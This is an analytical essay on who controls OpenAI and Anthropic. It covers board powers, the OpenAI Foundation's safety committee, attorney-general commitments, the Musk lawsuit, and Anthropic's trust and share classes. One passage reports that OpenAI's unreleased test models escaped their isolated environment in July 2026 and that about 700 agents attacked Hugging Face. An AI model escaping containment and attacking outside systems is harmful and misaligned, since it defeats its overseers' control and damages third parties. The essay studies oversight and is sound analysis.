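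Employees threatened to leave partly out of loyalty to Altman and partly because of money. Many were about to sell some of their stock to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and nobody expected the deal to go ahead at that price if the staff left.

On Tuesday night the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

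Nobody had overruled the directors. Microsoft owned only a minority of the for-profit side and had little say over who sat on the nonprofit's board, as Bloomberg Law pointed out that week, and the other investors had no vote either. The four directors could have stayed in office with all their legal powers, but they would have governed a company with almost no researchers. Microsoft, its main funder, would have employed those researchers, and it already owned the computers that ran OpenAI's models. It also had contractual rights to OpenAI's existing technology, which its new group could have built on. Holding out would probably have moved the work into an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give way.

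It is less clear how much this shows about safety decisions. The Economist suggested at the time that Altman's critics on the board may have thought he was pursuing new products with too little concern for safety. But OpenAI's management told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices and blamed a "breakdown in communications" (quoted in a second Fortune article, 2023). Governance experts told Fortune that the board's approach to the dismissal was a mess. Witnesses at a 2026 trial blamed poor legal advice, but the experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

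A board that ordered a six-week delay would be in a better position than the directors were in 2023. Its employees would keep their chief executive and most of the value of their stock, and it could show them the testers' results. The 2023 directors asked employees to give up much more and gave no reason. Legal control was not enough when nearly all the staff preferred to leave and a rich company was ready to hire them, but it may well be enough for a decision the staff can live with.

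### The plan to end nonprofit control

Ann Lipton, a business law professor at Tulane University, told Bloomberg Law that large investors might find a company split between a nonprofit and a for-profit less appealing after this. In October 2024, OpenAI's next investors supplied $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

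OpenAI announced its plan that December for a public-benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business. The nonprofit would own some of the PBC's stock, have only the control its shares gave it, and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that at this scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Former employees, labour groups, charities and Musk all objected. Their main legal argument concerned the directors' duties. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing company had to put its mission above everything else, whereas a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

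A second objection was that without the charity's control, only shareholders would be able to sue if the company ignored its mission. Attorneys general supervise charities, and they could supervise OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it.

Critics also thought the price was too low. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's valuation in its previous funding round and 9% of the valuation it was then negotiating. In return, the nonprofit would give up control and its right to all profits above the caps. Musk then offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected his bid, but the bid made the $30 billion figure harder to defend.

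The attorneys general had the most leverage. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California was also investigating. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor, by then chair of the board, attributed the decision to civic leaders and discussions with the two offices.

That left open how the nonprofit would keep control as OpenAI sold more stock. Michael Dorff, a corporate law scholar at UCLA, told Engadget that a majority of ordinary shares would work only for a while, since new shares would dilute the nonprofit's majority. A special share class with its own right to elect directors, which is what OpenAI chose, would last longer.

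### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the company's ordinary stock, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025), so it continued to depend on Microsoft's computers.

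The Foundation lost a good deal compared with the 2019 structure. It no longer manages the business or has a special right to govern AGI, and because profits are no longer capped, it has no claim to any excess. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the result worse than the old structure but much better than the December 2024 plan.

The Foundation also got a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation will receive these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the higher the price is above that threshold. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year.

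Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. As OpenAI describes it, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the threshold early earns nothing extra and a six-week delay in 2026 would barely matter. However, the warrant does reward gambles. Suppose one strategy is certain to multiply the share price by eight, and another has an equal chance of multiplying it by two or by fourteen. Both average eight, so the Foundation's ordinary stock has the same expected value, but only the second strategy gives the warrant any chance of paying out. The directors would not receive this money themselves, but they might be tempted to equate a larger endowment with a larger benefit to humanity.

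By OpenAI's own figure, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed. OpenAI has since sold more stock, which dilutes existing holders. It raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*) and a reported $11 billion at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the Foundation's stake has shrunk in the same proportion as Microsoft's, which was down to 24% by September 2026, the Foundation now holds an estimated 23%, worth nearly $290 billion at the November valuation.

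At the last detailed valuation, at the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

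In theory, a large shareholder with a duty to all of humanity should want more caution than other shareholders. The Foundation owns 23% of the stock, so it would lose $460 million from the six-week delay in the earlier example. Unlike a diversified fund, it is supposed to count all $10 billion of the harm that the delay prevents, which is more than twenty times its loss.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

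California and Delaware each agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments, though neither state formally approved it. OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main conditions. The two states' terms largely match.

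The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These powers come from a special share class called Class N, not from its ordinary stock, so the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

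Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes 23% of the stock against a removal, holders of about 87% of the remaining shares have to support the removal for it to pass. If the Foundation had sold its stock, 67% would be enough. The Foundation would appoint the replacement after any removal, so other shareholders could remove a director for being cautious but could not choose the successor.

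Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Bylaws from October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The company appears to have eight non-employee directors, so six would have to agree, and any three could block Altman's dismissal. The Foundation could first replace directors who objected, but that takes a majority of its own board, on which most of the same people sit.

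Both states insisted on the charter rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. California's agreement applies the rule to every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the company's board when it deals with such issues, but does not define "safety and security". The rule surely covers a decision to release a model that can break into corporate networks, but it may not cover a decision to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the attorneys general had not explicitly included lobbying.

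The wording of the mission matters more under a rule like this. Business Standard published a nonprofit scholar's finding that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission on its 2024 tax form. However, the agreement preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which a tax form does not amend. Delaware's announcement describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

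The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The company must give the committee "an effective approval right" by contract over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

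The committee could therefore order the six-week delay in the example even if the chief executive and the shareholders objected. As far as public documents show, this is the most direct safety power that a public-purpose body holds over any frontier AI company. The committee can use it without dismissing anyone, waiting for an election or persuading a judge.

The committee still needs to know that there is something to stop. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the safety information that the board receives. If executives don't tell the board about an alarming test, Kolter won't learn of it this way. The committee's wider authority to review safety practices may fill this gap, but the documents that would settle the question, including a September 2024 board resolution setting out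 the committee's powers, are not public.

**Overlap between the boards.** In October 2025, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI argued that the overlap avoided fragmented governance. The states required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. They also required directors on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each organisation.

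In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Few people are better qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board, including two bank executives whom OpenAI added to both boards in July.

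So when the Foundation's board considers removing the company's directors, most of its members are considering whether to remove themselves. Some directors also have other interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment campaigners published a year after the deal, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned stock in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. California's agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

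**Notice of changes.** The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware has a similar right to notice of significant changes in governance. Notice gives the state three weeks to prepare objections and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not include a veto. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before it releases a model.

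### Who can enforce the promises

| Commitment | Who can act if OpenAI breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and removes directors | The Foundation, through its Class N stock; the attorneys general, if the Foundation neglects its mission |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The Foundation, by replacing them; the attorneys general; possibly shareholders with enough stock to sue |
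| The committee can require precautions or halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general |
| At least two directors serve only the Foundation | The attorneys general |
| Advance notice of major changes | The attorneys general |

Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are everyone alive. Either state's attorney general could also sue the Foundation's directors for breach of fiduciary duty if, for example, they allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

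Members of the public cannot sue the Foundation to make it use its veto, just as they cannot sue the company's directors over the balancing duty. Outside enforcement therefore depends on two elected attorneys general and their successors, who have many other responsibilities. California's agreement opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI provides, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. A California attorney general who pressed the company too hard would have to consider whether it might leave.

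They have remained interested so far. Bracy reports that Bonta's office meets OpenAI's senior managers quarterly under the agreement, and that it confirmed in response to a records request that it was investigating the company. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened a separate inquiry into user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

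### Is the control illusory?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and had asked the attorneys general to reject the restructuring.

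Taylor replied to such criticism by insisting that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that no other company in the industry has stronger mission-focused governance. Jennings pointed to the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power over releases. Bonta maintained in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety. These answers describe what the Foundation may do, but Weissman's complaint was that it doesn't use its powers. OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

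In May 2026, Kolter testified in court that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also testified that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reported the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee acted. The delays show that the committee has used its authority, but if OpenAI was happy to wait, they are little evidence of what would happen if the company objected.

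A much harder test came two months later. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of its AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It did not realise until a week later that its own models were responsible for the attack.

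A right to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the models were unreleased. The committee might have prevented it by using its authority over development and its power to require precautions, if someone had told it about the warnings in time. By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

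The coalition also found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee monitor the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation does not need its own laboratory, but if a committee of part-time directors relies on the company for all its facts, the releases it stops will mostly be ones that the company's own testers have already warned it about.

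Calling the control "illusory" therefore goes too far, at least for releases. The committee can veto a release and seems to have used something close to a veto. Outside safety, the Foundation's control consists mainly of its power over directors. Weissman has a better case there, because the directors themselves largely hold that power.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, an early donor who left the board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026).

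OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so no charitable trust existed for him to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late. California allows three years for such claims, and Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017, while OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led to the removal of the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide the timing question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

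In April 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that Musk's lawsuit could undermine the October agreements and asked them to investigate Musk's conduct, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed.

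The case therefore settled almost nothing about the nonprofit's duties. The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether the creation of the 2019 company or the later removal of the caps had breached such a trust, or whether the Foundation now exercises enough control. Neither side can fairly cite the case as approval of OpenAI's structure or as proof that a charity was stolen. The testimony may have a more lasting effect, because it gave the public its first account of how the Safety and Security Committee works in practice.

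Musk said he would appeal. According to the Miami Herald, Gonzalez Rogers warned that an appeal might be difficult because the question of when the time limit ran out was factual, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove the claims that the jury never considered.

The attorneys general face a different time limit. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, and Bonta reserved all his rights in the October agreement. He or a successor could still ask a court to decide whether OpenAI's nonprofit has done its duty.

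## Who controls Anthropic?

Two groups share control of Anthropic. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, enough to fill the remaining board seats. Together the two groups can choose the whole board, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). As long as the founders agree among themselves, the other shareholders cannot elect a director, even if they all vote the same way.

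Anthropic's executives and board decide whether to release a model. The trustees influence that decision by choosing directors, and the founders by choosing directors and running the company. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, neither group has direct power to halt a release.

### The trust's design in 2023

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect its first director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. It created the trust in place of the committee when it closed its Series C funding round.

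Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, a transaction's costs and benefits for people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they pay or receive, but patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack had no chance to do so. Anthropic reasoned that ordinary corporate governance serves such people worse as externalities grow, and thought that AI might produce larger ones than any earlier technology. It wanted the trust to make most directors answerable to someone other than investors, so that they would have a reason to consider outsiders.

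The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Most trusts hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them, but a purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The lawyers who designed the Trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have to balance these aims, much as the directors do. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

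Someone other than a beneficiary must be able to enforce a purpose trust. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers mention no role for an attorney general like the ones who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. If the trustees approved everything the company did, only the company and its investors would have the right to sue them, and they would have little reason to do so.

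**The trustees.** The design calls for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, the interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity

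Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each serves a one-year term, which the lawyers defend as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. A trustee who loses the support of the other four can therefore be out within a year, although the company cannot dismiss trustees.

Matheny and Christiano left within about a year, and for a time the trust had only three members. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Shah chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later. When Anthropic introduced Bernanke, it described the trust as a body that works to hold the company to its mission.

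The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which gave the trustees the right to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It argued that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more once the company has larger effects on society. Starting gradually also left room to correct mistakes in what Anthropic called an experiment. Investors received a board seat in the same funding round.

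**Information and notice.** The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. It must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide by a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, includes among these the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trustees' directors time to object, but it does not give the trustees a veto.

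### The board and its empty seat

The trust's appointees seem to have first formed a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth trust-elected director out of seven directors in total. The other three were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur.

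The trust's appointees held a majority of the board for about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and in early October loops found that the trust had still not replaced him. Common shareholders had elected two of the other three directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected the third, Yasmin Razavi.

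With three directors on each side, ties became possible. The charter in force that autumn let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The empty seat therefore removed the trust's majority and gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote in such ties. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing another director.

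The listing in November 2026 also changed who elects the directors that the trust does not choose. Investors used to elect one of these directors separately. Now all shareholders with a general vote elect all of these directors together, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they have in effect gained the investors' seat.

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The founders' 50.1% of voting rights is not the basis for that status. Anthropic uses one of the resulting exemptions to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. The committee would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. The trust exists partly as a check on management, but its power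 to elect most of the board also allows the company's president to sit on this committee. The audit and compensation committees have only independent members. Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing.

### Five share classes

Anthropic's registration statement of October 26, 2026 sets out five classes of common stock, which separate votes from money almost completely.

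| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | None |
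| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, so they cannot vote for directors, though their money and computers may give them influence in other ways. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not affect the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole.

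The founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority of board seats apply to different decisions, so they shouldn't be added together or compared as stakes in the same vote. The founders can vote their 50.1% on a merger that needs shareholders' approval, but the trust has no vote on it. The trust fills Class T director seats without a vote by the founders.

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Let *V* be the number of votes that all the other shares carry on a general matter, and *F* the number that the Class F share carries. *F* has to be 50.1% of the total:

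*F* / (*F* + *V*) = 0.501, so *F* = *V* × 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004*V*.

Suppose the Class A shares carry 9 billion votes. The Class F share then carries about 9.04 billion. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the Class A votes rise to 10 billion and the Class F share's votes rise to about 10.04 billion, which is still 50.1% of the total. If the founders' votes had stayed at 9.04 billion, the founders would have held about 47.5% and lost their majority. A founder with ordinary ten-vote shares, such as Elon Musk at SpaceX, faces this kind of dilution.

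The final prospectus keeps this formula, according to the news site Libnanews, and Anthropic recalculates the share's weight for each vote. The formula counts all votes that could be cast, so low turnout helps the founders. If only 80% of Class A votes are cast, the Class F share accounts for nearly 56% of all votes cast.

The founders also own Class A stock. Financial Express lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and stock awards. If Amazon and Google hold nearly all the non-voting stock, the founders have roughly 18% of Class A. Voting together, they would control about 59% of a general vote while owning about 13% of the company.

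### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need more. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the company's elections alone, as Musk can at SpaceX. The Straits Times drew the same contrast when the plan became public, describing a structure that would spread power beyond the chief executive.

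Still, any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Those four would own about 7% of the company. Protos also noted that Benjamin Mann is not a member of Founder LLC, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum. Because there are seven founders, a tie on a yes-or-no question would require an abstention or a departure. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split three to three over a merger, and 60% of the Class A votes favour it, then 60% of the Class F votes also go in favour and the merger passes with 60% of the total. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome in a deadlock, and the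 founders have a large minority of the Class A vote but no special say in it.

This rule gives founders who are losing an argument a reason to compromise, because ordinary shareholders will decide the matter if the founders cannot agree. It could also tempt a founder who agrees with the ordinary shareholders to withhold a vote. Both situations may be rare, because the seven founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI.

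### After the founders

The Class F share can end in several ways, including the dissolution of Founder LLC. The main one applies if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain eligible under the terms of the prospectus. A further 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The whole process takes 540 days, or about 18 months.

The threshold allows control to become more concentrated than the original seven-member design suggests. If only three founders remain, the share survives and two of them form a majority. Those two could then direct 50.1% of the general vote in a company worth more than a trillion dollars, except on decisions that require a higher threshold.

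Once the Class F share is gone, the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board, while the Class A holders fill the other seats and decide general matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This slightly overstates the trustees' power, since the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, but they would become the most powerful single voter.

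The board will also become staggered at that point. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. Seven directors would form groups of two, two and three. If the Class T share had disappeared too, a hostile buyer with a majority of Class A stock would need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats. Delaware law generally protects directors on a staggered board from removal without cause, so the buyer could not speed this up by dismissing them.

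Such a buyer could not win a majority of the board while the trust's share remains in place, so staggering is mostly a backup. Large American companies have been abandoning staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic presumably wants one for that same reason, since it worries about its technology falling into the wrong hands.

### Who can overrule the trust?

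From the start, Anthropic gave shareholders a way to undo the trust. Its 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call these provisions a "kill switch" that lets investors terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

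Public accounts disagree about what it takes to use the switch:

- The Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries, gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power until November 2025, not counting the trust's own shares or non-voting preferred stock. A second route required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.
- Other accounts give a figure of 85%. This would fit Anthropic's plan for the threshold to rise.
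- An older version of the charter required the shareholders' threshold and also the approval of at least 75% of the board to change the provisions on the trust, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.
- In the charter of September 2026, loops found no override at all. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes.
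- Mowshowitz, reading the October prospectus, concluded that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

Most of this conflict arises because the accounts describe different periods and documents. The 75% figure is from an earlier period. The September charter governed the company only until the listing, which brought in Class E and Class F. An override missing from a charter could still exist in the trust's own agreement. The trust's lawyers had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment procedures, including the shareholder supermajority. If loops read the September charter correctly, the mechanism for removing the trust must have been in the trust agreement by then.

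When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a second contract, the "Voting Agreement", to which the trust is a party. The second could matter as much as the first, since it might, for example, commit the trust to electing certain kinds of directors. loops thought the listing might make both documents public.

Mowshowitz's answer is the most likely one for the listed company. It explains why Anthropic would give employees a class of stock with no financial rights and a vote on only a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. But the 75% and 85% figures predate these classes of stock, so they don't establish what majority the founders and employees would need now.

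Outside investors probably can't use the switch alone any more. If the old 85% threshold still applied and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders could block any attempt with their 50.1%. If only Class A shares counted, blocking would take just over 15%, and the founders could still do it with their roughly 18%, assuming their options and awards have turned into shares. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026 before the founders had their special share, saw the switch as protection for investors. Since the listing, it has mainly been a way for the founders to check the trust.

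### A dispute over a release

In the earlier example of a model that sometimes helps a novice break into a corporate network, the directors elected by the trust want the six-week delay. The founders, including Dario Amodei, want to release the model now, before a rival does.

The directors have to learn of a problem with a model before they can act on it. Amodei can release a model on his own authority unless the board has reserved the decision for itself. Two trust-elected directors on the safety and risk committee are well placed to hear of a problem. The trustees can ask for the test results, and have reportedly received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before releases. However, the known examples of actions that require advance notice to the trust do not include an ordinary release.

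If all four of the trust's seats are filled, its directors win the board vote four to three, and the company must wait to release the model. If one seat is empty, the vote is tied at three to three. Amodei would break the tie in favour of release if the listed company's charter kept the tie-breaking rule from September. The trustees could elect a fourth director that week, but by October they had left the seat empty for about five months, and a qualified candidate without conflicts of interest may be hard to find quickly.

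One dissenter among the four would be at least as bad as an empty seat. The trustees can remove a director whose judgement they distrust, but they cannot tell a director how to vote. A director who has weighed the interests carefully and favours the release has done nothing wrong under the charter.

If the board orders the delay, the founders' 50.1% does not help them much, because shareholders cannot overturn a board decision and the founders have no vote on the Class T directors. They could try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, but a listed company usually needs several weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, and the dispute is about a six-week delay. The trust's directors should win this dispute if there are four of them and they agree.

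They are in a weaker position if they want to shelve the model permanently, because the founders would have time to organise an override and also run the company. Amodei could delay carrying out the decision, and the board would then have to decide whether to dismiss him. The trust cannot dismiss him itself. After the crisis at OpenAI, when the trust elected only one of Anthropic's five directors, a company spokesperson told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus.

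The four trust-elected directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board, since their votes fill his seat. The directors would also have to persuade the six other founders and thousands of employees to stay. OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees could make the same threat. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees and founders together might also have enough votes to end the trust's power to elect directors.

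The opposite dispute, in which Amodei wants the delay and the trust's directors do not, may be more likely. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or helped to run large organisations, and none of them made a career in AI safety, while the founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely. Amodei could hold the model back until the board ordered him to release it. The majority of trust-elected directors would then be pushing for speed, while the founders' influence would favour caution. Mowshowitz has a related worry, that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Narasimhan's job partly eases this worry, because a drug company constantly has to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

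### Criticism, and Anthropic's reasons

Critics long suspected that the trust could do nothing that shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details that would show otherwise. "Powerless" looks too strong for the trust as of late 2026, since it can elect four directors and could probably win a short dispute. The complaint about secrecy has held up better, because the trust's lasting power depends on an override clause and is hard to assess without seeing that clause.

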